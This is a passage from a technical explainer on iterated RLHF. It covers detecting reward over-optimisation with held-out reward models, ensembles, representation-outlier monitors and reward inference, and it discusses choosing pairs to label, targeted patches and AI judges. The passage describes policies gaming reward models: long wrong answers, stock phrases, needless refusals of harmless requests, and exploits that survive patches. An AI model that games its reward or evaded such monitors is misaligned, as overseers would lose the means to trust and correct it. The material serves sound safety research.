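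Such comparisons are slow and expensive. Estimating one win rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 of them, and even that precision is too coarse near the peak. On the invented curve, the policies at 225 and 625 nats are both within 0.2 points of the best one. If those points are on the Bradley-Terry scale, judges would prefer the best policy over either only about 54% of the time. A developer can't find the exact peak this way but only needs to notice a clear decline, because policies that are hard to tell apart are about equally good.

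Judges can still miss a clear decline if they share the reward model's preferences. In the 2019 summarisation experiments, labellers preferred the output of a policy that mostly copied sentences, so another round of comparisons by the same people would have recorded progress.

Human comparisons are expensive, so it makes sense to watch cheaper signals during training and pay for comparisons when one of those signals changes. Some teams also use a rule of thumb, such as the win-rate ceiling that developers at Meta adopted.

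### A second reward model, or several

A standard test for overfitting in supervised learning is to check a model on held-out data. Bai and colleagues adapted this test to reward models. They split their comparisons randomly into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each, a *train* model and a *test* model. They then optimised policies against the train model only and scored the policies' responses with both.

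The train and test models' scores agreed early in training, but the test model's score later fell below the train model's. In the main experiment, this happened after about 150,000 training samples. By then, the policy had learned to exploit quirks of the train model that the test model did not share because it was trained on different comparisons.

The team repeated the experiment with policies of seven sizes. In one series, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model. The method needs no new judgements, but each reward model learns from only half the data.

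An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same responses. If they disagree strongly about a response, at least some of them must be wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data from the same pretrained network. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers combined the five scores in three ways:

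$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i} R_i \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{uncertainty}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\text{Var}_i(R_i)$$

They tested these as rewards to optimise, in a simulation with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the worst-case score and the variance penalty prevented over-optimisation, but the plain mean didn't when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the two conservative scores reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when the team added a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate it, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

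A developer could use the same ensemble to detect over-optimisation, by plotting how much its members disagree during training and stopping when disagreement rises. Coste and colleagues didn't test this, but their PPO results suggest it would miss some over-optimisation. A policy trained on the worst-case score can exploit a response only if all five members overrate it. Some over-optimisation remained, so the five must have shared some mistakes, which disagreement would not have revealed.

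### Why similar data produce the same blind spot

Two reward models trained on similar comparisons learn from the same judges, with the same biases, about responses from the same policies. Splitting the comparisons randomly between the models leaves the same gaps in both halves. If the models also start from the same pretrained network, they are likely to pick up the same shortcuts, because the same features are easy for both to learn.

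In the invented question-answering task, a reward model that mostly rewarded length fitted the first batch exactly as well as one that rewarded only correctness. Splitting that batch in two leaves the same ambiguity in both halves. If the reward models trained on the two halves both learn $r = 0.5c + 1.0L$, the train and test scores agree throughout the run, even when only 0.4% of the policy's answers are correct.

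An ensemble helps only if its members settle on different solutions. Suppose one model learns $r = 0.5c + 1.0L$ and another learns $r = 2.2c$. They agree on every pair in the first batch but not on the later responses:

| Response | First model | Second model | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and wrong | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short and correct | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.85 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

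The mean still ranks the wrong answer higher, while both conservative scores rank the correct one higher. With two copies of the first model, all three methods would rank the wrong answer higher. The comparison assumes that the models share a zero point. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a developer has to align the scores first, or a harmless constant difference will count as disagreement.

In practice, reward models share some errors but not others. Suppose that a reward model's score is the sum of true quality, an error it shares with a second reward model, and an error of its own, all independent and normally distributed, with variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. By the same reasoning as in the formula for noise, responses that the first model scores 3 points above average have a true quality only $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ points above average, on average, while the second model scores them $3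 \times (0.5 + 0.3) = 2.4$ points above average. The developer sees a gap of 0.6 points between the two models, but the first model's scores are 1.5 points too high.

A growing gap is therefore good evidence of over-optimisation, but a small one is weak evidence of safety. Bai and colleagues call their own experiment inconclusive because the two reward models may fail together. Simulations can have the same problem, and Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to human judges.

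A second reward model is more informative if it is trained on data from other judges or other policies. For example, the needless refusals in *Which Preferences to Train On?* were detected with a reward model that was not used in training.

### Tracking length and stock phrases

Some signs of reward hacking are visible in the text of the responses. A developer can plot the average length of responses, the share that contain a refusal, or how often a particular phrase appears, such as one recommending therapy. These measures are very easy to compute, and a sudden change in one helps the developer decide which responses to read first.

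Simple heuristics catch only what the developer thought to count. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested them on three sets of responses, some of which exploited a flaw in the reward. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hacked response above a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Response length scored 0.79 where the flaw was a preference for long answers. The heuristics scored only 0.63 on excessive caution and 0.58 on over-optimisation in a simulation with a gold reward.

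A feature that holds steady doesn't prove safety either, especially if training penalises it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that adding a length correction to the training objective changed the relation between distance and win rate but didn't stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. The same paper finds that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length, so the check is probably most useful for them.

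### Outliers in the reward model's internal representation

A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers before it computes a score. If hacked responses produce unusual lists, a developer could detect them without specifying the flaw in advance. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model called InfoRM for this purpose. One part of the network compresses the response into a representation, and a second part computes the reward from it. Training favours representations that predict the judges' choices and penalises them for retaining any other information about the response.

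The researchers then measure how far each of the policy's responses lies from those of the starting model in this compressed space. They use the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

where $s$ is the representation of the response, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance for the starting model's responses. It counts a deviation as large if it is large compared with the usual variation in that direction. Suppose there are two independent dimensions with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and a response is 0.5 away from the mean in both. The first deviation is ordinary, but the second is five standard deviations, and the squared distance is $0.25 + 25 = 25.25$. If the starting model's responses are normally distributed, only 1% of them have a squared distance above 9.2, so this response counts as an outlier.

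The paper's MOP score is the share of the policy's responses that pass this 1% threshold. It scores responses one at a time, whereas measures such as maximum mean discrepancy compare two whole sets of samples. The team tested it with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and, across the whole study, 15 datasets. When policies trained against a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Their win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4, fell in the later stages of training. GPT-4 also labelled individual responses as hacked if they were overcautious, off target, wordy or repetitive, and these responses formed a distinct group with much larger distances. Euclidean and cosine distance didn't separate them clearly.

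The pattern didn't appear in the representation of a standard reward model, so a team has to train an InfoRM to use the method. The team can still train the policy against another reward model and use the InfoRM only to monitor the run, as in these experiments.

MOP needs careful interpretation because an outlier is a response unlike the starting model's, and a policy that learned something new and useful might also produce outliers. The researchers found that normal responses stayed close to the starting model's, but GPT-4 sorted normal from hacked responses using a list of known faults, so this is weaker evidence about unfamiliar faults. The compression could also discard evidence of a flaw that the judges' choices never reflected. The researchers also remove extreme samples to make the starting distribution closer to Gaussian, so more than 1% of ordinary responses may pass the threshold,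 which makes a rise in MOP during training more informative than its level.

Training against InfoRM also changes what the policy learns. With Llama 2, the InfoRM policy won 58.5% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts against a policy trained on a standard reward model, and lost 13.9%. Its advantage was less consistent against a policy trained on a standard reward model with a KL penalty. On harmlessness prompts with Qwen 2.5, the InfoRM policy won 29.7% and lost 37.8%. With an added penalty on the Mahalanobis distance, it won 33.9% and lost 27.1%. Runs with this penalty also had very low MOP, but that is weaker evidence than it looks because the policy was trained to reduce the same distance that MOP uses.

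### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Beigi and colleagues start from the finished policy and work out what it seems to have been optimising. Their method, IR3, uses only responses from the policy before and after training. It relies on the formula for the ideal policy, rearranged to give the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

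In the invented task, the policy trained at $\beta = 0.5$ gave the short correct answer 40% of the time instead of 99%, and the long wrong one 60% of the time instead of 1%. This change in behaviour is enough to detect the reward model's mistake. The logarithms of the two ratios, 40/99 and 60/1, differ by 5.0, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 2.5, which is exactly how much more reward the faulty model gave the wrong answer.

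Real responses are too varied to count like this, so IR3 trains a new reward network on sets of five responses to the same prompt, one from the trained policy and four from the starting model. The network learns to score the trained policy's response highest, and in doing so approximates the log ratio.

A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then splits the new reward into many small contributions from interpretable features. To find suspicious features, the researchers collect known examples of hacking and pick out the features that raise the reward on them by at least two standard deviations more than usual. They found 22 such features for length bias, including needless elaboration, restatement and caveats, and 19 for excessive caution, including stock refusals and hedging.

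In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals, although the paper's introduction claims at least 0.89 throughout. Policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons with the original policies, so the two were hard to tell apart. The suspicious part of the reward was a better detector of hacked responses than either the proxy reward or simple heuristics:

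| Type of hacking | Proxy reward | Simple heuristic | IR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with a gold reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Length bias | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

These are AUROC values. The abstract also claims a precision above 90%, but the closest figure in the results, the average precision across thresholds, is between 0.78 and 0.84.

The team then retrained the policies on a reward that penalised the suspicious features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

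Developers can't use IR3 to decide when to stop a run, because it works only once training is over. That matters less when there are several rounds, because developers inspect the finished policy anyway and can return to an earlier snapshot. The more serious limitation is that IR3 needs roughly 100 to 500 known examples of hacking. If a new round produces a new kind of flaw, someone has to notice it and collect examples before IR3 can trace it to particular features.

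## Choosing what people should judge next

At the end of a round, the developer has a new policy, perhaps some suspected flaws, and a budget for more judgements. The quality of the next reward model will depend on which responses people are asked to compare. Some should come from the current policy, but the reward model may learn very little from a batch drawn only from the policy's latest version.

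### Judging what the current policy writes

People should judge the policy's latest output partly because optimisation brings out the responses that the reward model overrates. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out another reason, which is that even the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the judges compared. Suppose judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, but A to C only 60% of the time. The first two figures put A 2 points above C, which implies an 88% preference, while the third puts it only 0.4 points above. No set of scores fits all three, so the best fit is closest to the pairs that are most common in the data. When the policy starts to write different responses, the mix of pairs changes and the best scores change with it. The paper concludes that developers have to relearn the reward model completely at each iteration. It also considers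 pairwise models, which depend much less on the mix, at least in the ideal case that it analyses.

*On-policy data* are judgements of responses that the current policy generated. Lambert explains that practitioners also use the term more loosely for text from the current family of models. He adds that the need for such data is not well documented, although the reports on early versions of Claude and on Llama 2 describe several stages of RLHF, which is consistent with that need.

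### When the answers grow alike

Optimisation concentrates the policy's probability on fewer responses, so two samples for the same prompt may be nearly identical. Judges then choose more or less at random, and their choice reveals little. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the information that one comparison gives about a feature's weight is

$$I = p(1-p)\,(\Delta f)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge chooses one particular response and $\Delta f$ is the difference in the feature between the two. In the invented question-answering task, suppose that both answers are wrong, so that $p = 0.5$. If one is 300 words longer than the other, $\Delta f$ is 3 and the comparison gives 2.25 units of information about the weight on length. If one is only 10 words longer, it gives 0.0025. Judges would have to compare 900 such near-copies to reveal as much as one pair with a clear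 difference.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative, and the model's 16 responses included "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A person's choice between those two gives no information about the right answer, but a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" does.

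Developers can restore the contrast by taking the two responses from different stages of training. In the invented task, a pair rarely includes both a correct and a wrong answer when both responses come from the starting model, or both from the most heavily optimised policy. When one response comes from each, about 99 in 100 pairs include a correct and a wrong answer.

Pairs like these can also mislead the reward model. If the late policy loses most comparisons and happens to open every answer with a greeting, the reward model may learn to penalise greetings. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case in which every pair contained one response from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and one from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The larger model's response always counted as better. Fine-tuning on these pairs with DPO worked well, but a reward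 model trained on them gained 0.10 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, while one trained on random pairs from 30 different models gained 0.28. The researchers attribute the weak result to a lack of diversity. Drawing on several snapshots, and sometimes taking both responses from the same one, makes it harder for a reward model to succeed by recognising which snapshot wrote each response.

### Best-of-*n* samples and adversarial prompts

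Best-of-$n$ sampling produces high-scoring responses without training a new policy. With $n = 16$ it moves the distribution by only 1.8 nats, so the responses keep most of their variety. It also exposes the reward model's errors, because judges see the responses it scores highest. In the invented task, the starting model gives the long wrong answer 1% of the time, but best-of-16 sampling with the faulty reward model returns it 15% of the time. About 25% of pairs of these samples contain one correct and one wrong answer.

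However, best-of-$n$ sampling makes a rare flaw only somewhat more common. If the starting model shows a flaw once in 10,000 responses, best-of-16 sampling will return it about once in 600. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can learn to show the same flaw all the time, so best-of-$n$ samples can't fully replace the policy's own output.

Ordinary users seldom ask for dangerous instructions, so a random sample of prompts will contain few requests on which a policy could fail badly. Adversarial prompts, which try to provoke harm, can fill this gap, as in Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data, but only if the responses include one worth preferring.

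For a chat model, new pairs should also include conversations that the current policy has conducted from the start. The same team found that much of its reward model's overestimate of the trained policies came from the prompts. The reward model had scored single replies at the end of conversations written by other models, whereas the crowdworkers talked to the policies themselves, so each policy's earlier replies shaped what it had to answer next.

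### The 2022 experiment

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, noticed that their reward models became less accurate when both responses in a pair had high scores. They suspected a shortage of data on good responses and proposed *iterated online RLHF*. It followed the basic loop. Crowdworkers compared responses as they talked to the latest policies, and the researchers trained new reward models on the old and new comparisons together. "Online" is an unusual label for this, since they trained new models at each iteration instead of updating the same one continually.

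They began with 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of responses from the starting model. Another 52,000 came from a best-of-$n$ system, usually with $n = 16$. The last 22,000 came from policies that they updated roughly once a week for about five weeks. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce the variety of a policy's output, so they offered crowdworkers several snapshots at once, from different points in training and different iterations. This also let the researchers compare the snapshots with one another.

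Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to earlier ones that had learned from only the first two sources. But the newer policies also had about 20% more data and improved training settings, so the team ran a controlled comparison. It trained one reward model on the roughly 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses, and another on the same number of comparisons split evenly among the three sources, about 15,000 from each. It then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, using identical settings and training only for helpfulness. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from the two runs and clearly preferred the policy whose reward model had learned from the mixture.

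The mixture contained 29,000 fewer comparisons from the starting model, but this probably had little effect. According to a formula the team fitted to its helpfulness data, going from 15,000 to 44,000 comparisons of the same kind raises a reward model's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

The experiment is good evidence that newer responses are more useful than additional old ones. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the trained policies, because the mixture also contained the best-of-$n$ data. The researchers also warn that the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been better for reasons unrelated to the responses. Because crowdworkers provided both the training labels and the final evaluation, the mixture may partly have taught the policy to please crowdworkers.

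### Why accuracy can fall while the loop makes progress

The team's final reward model was 74% accurate on pairs from the starting model, 70% on best-of-$n$ pairs and 67% on pairs from the trained policies. The newer pairs were harder to predict, but these figures all come from one reward model, so they don't show that the reward model got worse from one iteration to the next.

Newer pairs can be harder to judge just because both responses are good. Suppose a reward model scored every response at its true quality, and all pairs in a test set had the same gap in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model would match people's choices on 74% of pairs with a gap of 1.05 points, 70% with a gap of 0.85 and 67% with a gap of 0.71. Even a perfect reward model would therefore lose 7 percentage points of accuracy if the gap between the policy's responses shrank by about a third.

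The same drop could mean that the reward model scores the new text inaccurately. A developer can distinguish the two explanations by comparing the model's predicted probabilities with how often judges agree with it. If judges agree on about 70% of the pairs where it predicts 70%, the pairs are close in quality. If they agree on 70% of the pairs where it predicts 95%, the reward model is overconfident and more data should help.

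Testing the old and new reward models on the same new pairs also helps. In the invented task, the old model agrees with judges on 10% of the pairs that contain a long wrong answer and a short correct one, and the retrained model agrees on 90%. If both models did equally badly on a new set of pairs, the developer could reasonably suspect that the judges were choosing almost at random.

### Letting the reward model choose the pairs

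*Active selection* uses the current reward model to help choose which pairs people judge. A common rule is to pick pairs whose outcome is uncertain. But a prediction near 50% can mean either that the reward model has seen too little data or that judges are divided, and more labels help much less when judges are divided. Measuring how much predictions vary across an ensemble of reward models can distinguish the two cases. If every member predicts 50%, the variance is zero, which suggests that judges are divided. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, which suggests too little data.

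Asghari and colleagues use this variance to choose which pairs to label. They attach 100 small networks to one shared reward model. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs, and the pair with the highest variance goes to the judge, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched a policy trained offline on 200,000. Active selection was only part of the reason, because the method also updated the policy and the reward model after every 64 labels. The paper's headline figure, a thousandfold saving at a million labels, is a projection that extends the offline curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the offline experiment used.

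Melikidze and colleagues compared several selection rules on the same prompts. Thirty open models wrote the responses, and a large language model judged them. The gains below are relative to the same base model. They are averaged over four benchmarks for models trained with DPO and measured on RewardBench 2 for reward models.

| How each pair was chosen | Gain after DPO | Gain for a reward model |
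|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that are probably among the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.008 after DPO, and below 0.02 for reward models, as noise. By that standard, choosing uncertain pairs was no better than choosing at random for reward models, and worse for DPO. Pairs whose gap in quality could plausibly be large did best for both. The researchers argue that two strong answers give an ambiguous label, while a clear difference in quality gives a less noisy one.

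Choosing which pairs to label reduced the number of labels needed for DPO more than for reward models. With the best selection rules, DPO produced better policies from 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than from 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full set, only about a third fewer. These figures don't include the compute needed to generate 30 responses to every prompt.

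In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from selecting pairs instead of sampling them at random. They used DPO to train models of up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of the policy's own responses. Their selection rule first picked the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap between the two responses. Win rates were no better than with random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The rule did help Gemma 2B, a fragile model. With one of the judges, its average score on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points when it was trained on random pairs but stayed level with selected pairs. The size of the drop varied widely between runs.

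Part of the disagreement may come from the pool of responses, since thirty models of very different strength offer larger gaps to choose from than one policy's samples do. That can't be the whole explanation, because Asghari and colleagues also chose among the current policy's samples. Theory doesn't settle the disagreement either. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the number of labels its method needs, but the bound varies from problem to problem. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that some established exploration rules can be inefficient.

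None of these measurements of language models used fresh human labels. People may be harder to learn from, because a crowd can contain groups with different tastes. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a study of control tasks, lists this as a likely difficulty for its methods. A developer can also choose who judges each pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey from a statistical perspective, describes methods that send each comparison to the annotator whose expertise should be most useful.

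Selection by uncertainty also misses any error that all members of an ensemble share. If they have all learned to reward length, they will all score a long wrong answer higher, and the rule will never send that pair to a judge. A rule that selects pairs with the largest predicted gap would pick it quickly. A random sample can also catch such errors. If a flaw appears in 1% of pairs, 300 random pairs have a 95% chance of containing at least one example. Random pairs also give a fair estimate of the reward model's accuracy, unlike pairs chosen for their difficulty.

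### Small patches and slow, broad collection

When developers already know of a flaw, they can write or collect pairs that target it. The InternLM2 team, which released a family of open language models in 2024, did this alongside broader collection, calling the targeted work the *fast path* and the broader work the *slow path*.

On the fast path, the team looked for reward hacking after each round of PPO, which was easy to spot in the policy's responses late in a run. To highlight a reward-hacking pattern, the team built preference pairs that contrasted responses from early and late versions of the policy. It reports that adding 20 to 100 of these pairs to the training data largely stopped the reward model from rewarding that pattern.

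On the slow path, professional annotators compared responses from the starting model and from early and late PPO policies to make the reward model more reliable on high-scoring responses in general. Labelling took so long that each round used only the judgements available when it began, which might not include any of the latest policy's responses. The team completed three rounds and gathered thousands of patches and online preference pairs.

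It may seem odd that 100 pairs could change a reward model trained on up to 2.4 million. Part of the reason is that pairs the model already predicts correctly hardly affect it, and InternLM2's loss function exaggerates this. For a pair that the reward model predicts with probability $p$, the loss is

$$-\Big(1-2\max\big(0,\;p-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^{2}\log p$$

A pair that the model gets wrong at $p = 0.1$ has a loss 22 times as large as one that it gets right at $p = 0.9$ under the ordinary loss, and about 550 times as large under this version.

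A patch also works more easily if the old data left the question open. The first batch in the invented task did, so a few contrary pairs could change the model's preference. If the original judges had preferred long answers, thousands of old pairs would counteract the patch. The figure of 20 to 100 is therefore not a general rule, and the InternLM2 Technical Report doesn't support it with a controlled comparison.

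### When a patch only moves the exploit

A patch can fit its own pairs perfectly and leave the flaw in place. Suppose that the late policy in the invented task ends all its long wrong answers with an offer of further help, while the early policy never does. Let $f$ be 1 when an answer contains the offer. The developer adds 50 pairs in which the short correct answer beats the long wrong one. Retraining could produce

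$$r = 0.5c + 1.0L - 4.7f$$

The long wrong answer now scores $4.0 - 4.7 = -0.7$, and the short correct one still scores 1.5. The short answer's lead of 2.2 matches the judges' 90% preference. The scores on the first batch haven't changed, because none of those answers contained the offer. But if the policy leaves the offer out, its long wrong answer scores 4.0 again.

Adding a few pairs whose long wrong answers lack the offer would prevent this. The correct answer would then have to lead by 2.2 with or without the offer, and together with the first batch that leaves only $r = 2.2c$. A patch is thus more likely to generalise if its examples share the flaw but differ in everything else, including topic, wording and format. Fifty samples from one late snapshot may all share the same habits, so taking examples from several runs or rewriting some by hand should help.

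To check whether the exploit has moved, which accuracy on the patch itself can't show, the developer could keep back some variants of the flaw, such as the same trick on another topic, and see whether their scores fall too. Another test is to draw many new responses, rank them with the patched reward model and read the top ones. If they have a flaw closely related to the old one, the patch was too narrow.

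Some flaws are easier to fix by supplying better responses than by penalizing bad ones. If a patch had lowered the reward for the stock advice to seek therapy that Bai and colleagues' policy gave, the next policy might have settled on a different stock answer. When no version of the policy writes good responses, people have to write them or get them from another model.

### Labels from AI judges

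Developers can also ask a language model, or an existing reward model, to choose the better response. These labels are quick and cheap enough that developers can judge each new policy immediately, without the delay in InternLM2's slow path. Lambert notes that many newcomers to RLHF use no human data, and that nobody outside the laboratories knows the mix of human and AI labels used to train the latest models.

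How much these labels are worth depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CoAct*, derive a bound for training on $N_o$ correct labels together with $N_{ai}$ AI labels, a share $\epsilon$ of which are wrong at random. The shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks by a factor of at least

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{N_{ai}(1-2\epsilon)^2}{N_o}}$$

With 1,000 correct labels and 10,000 AI labels, the factor is 2.1 if 20% of the AI labels are wrong and 1.2 if 40% are. Even an AI judge that is often wrong helps if its errors are random.

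Systematic errors are different, because more labels from the same source don't correct them. Suppose 1,000 human labels favour the short correct answer 90% of the time, while an AI judge biased towards long answers favours the wrong one in 80% of 10,000 pairs. In the combined data the correct answer wins only 26% of the time, so the reward model learns to prefer the wrong one. More labels from the same judge would lower that share further. People have systematic biases too, and Lambert lists flattery, wordiness and a strong opening among the things that sway labels. He also mentions an idea inspired by John Schulman, one of the researchers behind PPO, that the person who writes a prompt perhaps shouldn't judge the answers, to avoid rewarding flattery. With several annotators, some individual quirks may cancel out, whereas a single AI judge applies the same bias to every pair.

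Xu and colleagues try to use trusted labels where the AI labels are likely to be wrong. Their model answers each problem several times, and the most common final answer counts as the better response. When the answers vary a lot, the pair goes to a trusted judge. Some pairs go to the judge even when the answers agree, if the problem is unlike those the judge has already confirmed, because a model can repeat the same mistake. On a test of school mathematics, one model's accuracy rose from 23.5% to 37.6% after two rounds, while a model trained on randomly chosen trusted labels reached 34.6% after four. Some of that lead came from the additional AI-labelled data. On harder problems, random selection was ahead after the first round, by 11.4% to 8.5%, and the method's advantage appeared only later. The method needs final answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't carry over directly to essays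 or advice.

A weak AI judge can make a failing policy look successful. Oh and colleagues used a small reward model, built on DeBERTa, both to label pairs and to measure win rates. Some of their policies beat the starting model in more than 90% of the reward model's comparisons while losing over 10 points on general benchmarks. The win rate didn't reflect this decline because the policies had been trained on labels from the same reward model that evaluated them.

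## What to carry from one round to the next

Once new judgements arrive, the developer has to decide how much to keep from earlier rounds. This means choosing which preference pairs to train the next reward model on, which reward model or combination of models to train the policy against, and which version of the policy to start training from. Each choice can preserve mistakes from earlier rounds as well as useful information.

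Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared options for all three in a simulation with a gold model.

| Decision | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Preference data | The latest round's pairs, all pairs pooled, or a fixed-size sample from every round |
| Reward | The latest reward model, the mean or minimum of all rounds' scores, or one model with averaged weights |
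| Policy's start | The starting model, the previous policy, or a point between the last round's start and finish |

The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, fine-tuned on demonstrations from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions and answers. In each round, the previous policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose between them. The researchers then trained a new reward model of 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, starting each time from the same pretrained network. They optimised the policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a KL coefficient of 0.0001, which did little to prevent over-optimisation.

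The experiments ran for four rounds, with eight random seeds for every configuration except one. That one had four seeds, and it restarted the policy each round and used only the latest data and the latest reward model. It is the baseline for several of the comparisons, so small differences from it are uncertain.

### Old judgements and new ones

A network that trains only on new pairs can lose what it learned from the old ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In the second batch of the invented question-answering task, the correct answer is 300 words shorter than the wrong one. Each training step on these pairs raises $a$, the weight on correctness, and lowers $b$, the weight on length, by three times as much, until $a - 3b = 2.2$. Where training ends depends on where it began and on whether the first batch is still in the data:

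| How the developer retrains | $a$ | $b$ | Predicted preference for the correct answer, new pairs | The same, old pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On both batches | 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| On new pairs only, continuing from the old model | 0.97 | −0.41 | 90% | 57% |
| On new pairs only, with $a$ and $b$ starting at zero | 0.22 | −0.66 | 90% | 29% |

All three models fit the new pairs equally well, but the two that did not use the first batch now penalise length. The last of the three would score the wrong answer higher on the early questions. A test on the latest batch alone would not show this, so developers should keep some held-out pairs from every round.

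Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of combining data from successive rounds and found that pooling all of it worked best. To vary only the data, they restarted the policy from the starting model and used only the latest reward model. First-round policies fell to negative gold rewards once their KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, gold rewards stayed positive at such distances with all three methods. Pooling gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second round.

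The paper's introduction calls the advantage of pooling dramatic, but the results section says only that the other two methods "do not quite match" it. Much of the advantage may come from the amount of data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 pairs to learn from, while the other two had 1,000. Gao and colleagues found, though in a different setup, that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so extra pairs may be unusually valuable at this scale.

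The two methods that used 1,000 pairs each provide a fairer test of old data against new. A sample drawn from every round did slightly better than the latest 1,000 pairs. Including each instruction only once in the sample brought another small gain at some distances. Old pairs were therefore about as useful as new ones in this experiment, but the large gain came from having more pairs.

Pooling also takes more training. If each round adds 1,000 pairs and each reward model trains on all the pairs collected so far, four rounds of training use 10,000 pairs in total, compared with 4,000 if each model uses only its own round. For a large project, the extra training usually costs little compared with collecting the judgements, so saving compute is a poor reason to discard old ones. It makes more sense to discard them if the task has changed or the labels were bad.

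### Replaying a share of the old data

Another option is to continue training the old reward model on new pairs mixed with a small share of old ones, a method called *replay*. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, uses replay in an iterative version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the policy writes several responses to each question and learns from how each one scores relative to the group. In each round, the team builds a new training set for the reward model from the policy's latest responses and continues training the old reward model on it, mixing in "10% of historical data". The policy then resumes training from where it stopped, and the KL penalty now measures its distance from that point.

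The team ran two rounds and reports significant improvement on two mathematics benchmarks, mostly in the first round. It didn't compare 10% with other shares, so another share might work better. The labels depended on whether the final answer was correct, which a program can check, so old and new labels followed the same standard. Human judges may change their standards over time.

The share of old pairs matters more when the reward model can't fit both old and new pairs. In the invented task, a model that measures both correctness and length reaches $r = 2.2c$ with any mixture, given enough judgements. A network that can only measure length can't fit both. With one old pair for every nine new ones, its best weight on length is −0.6, close to the −0.7 it would learn from new pairs alone, so ten per cent is too little to prevent most of the forgetting.

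*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) takes a similar approach without new human labels. It mixes preference pairs from the first round, labelled by the original reward model, with pairs that compare the updated policy's responses to the previous policy's. According to the paper, the first kind limits forgetting and the second helps the reward model follow the improving policy. However, because the original reward model supplied the old labels, they can preserve its errors along with its knowledge.

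Newer batches contain information that older ones lack. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that reward models did only modestly better than chance on batches collected after their training. Policies can also forget. One version of Llama 2 got worse at writing rhymes after training on samples from only the preceding round.

### Reweighting old pairs

If new judgements are unavailable, a developer can still make old pairs count more when they resemble what the current policy writes. The standard technique is *importance weighting*. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply each pair's loss by

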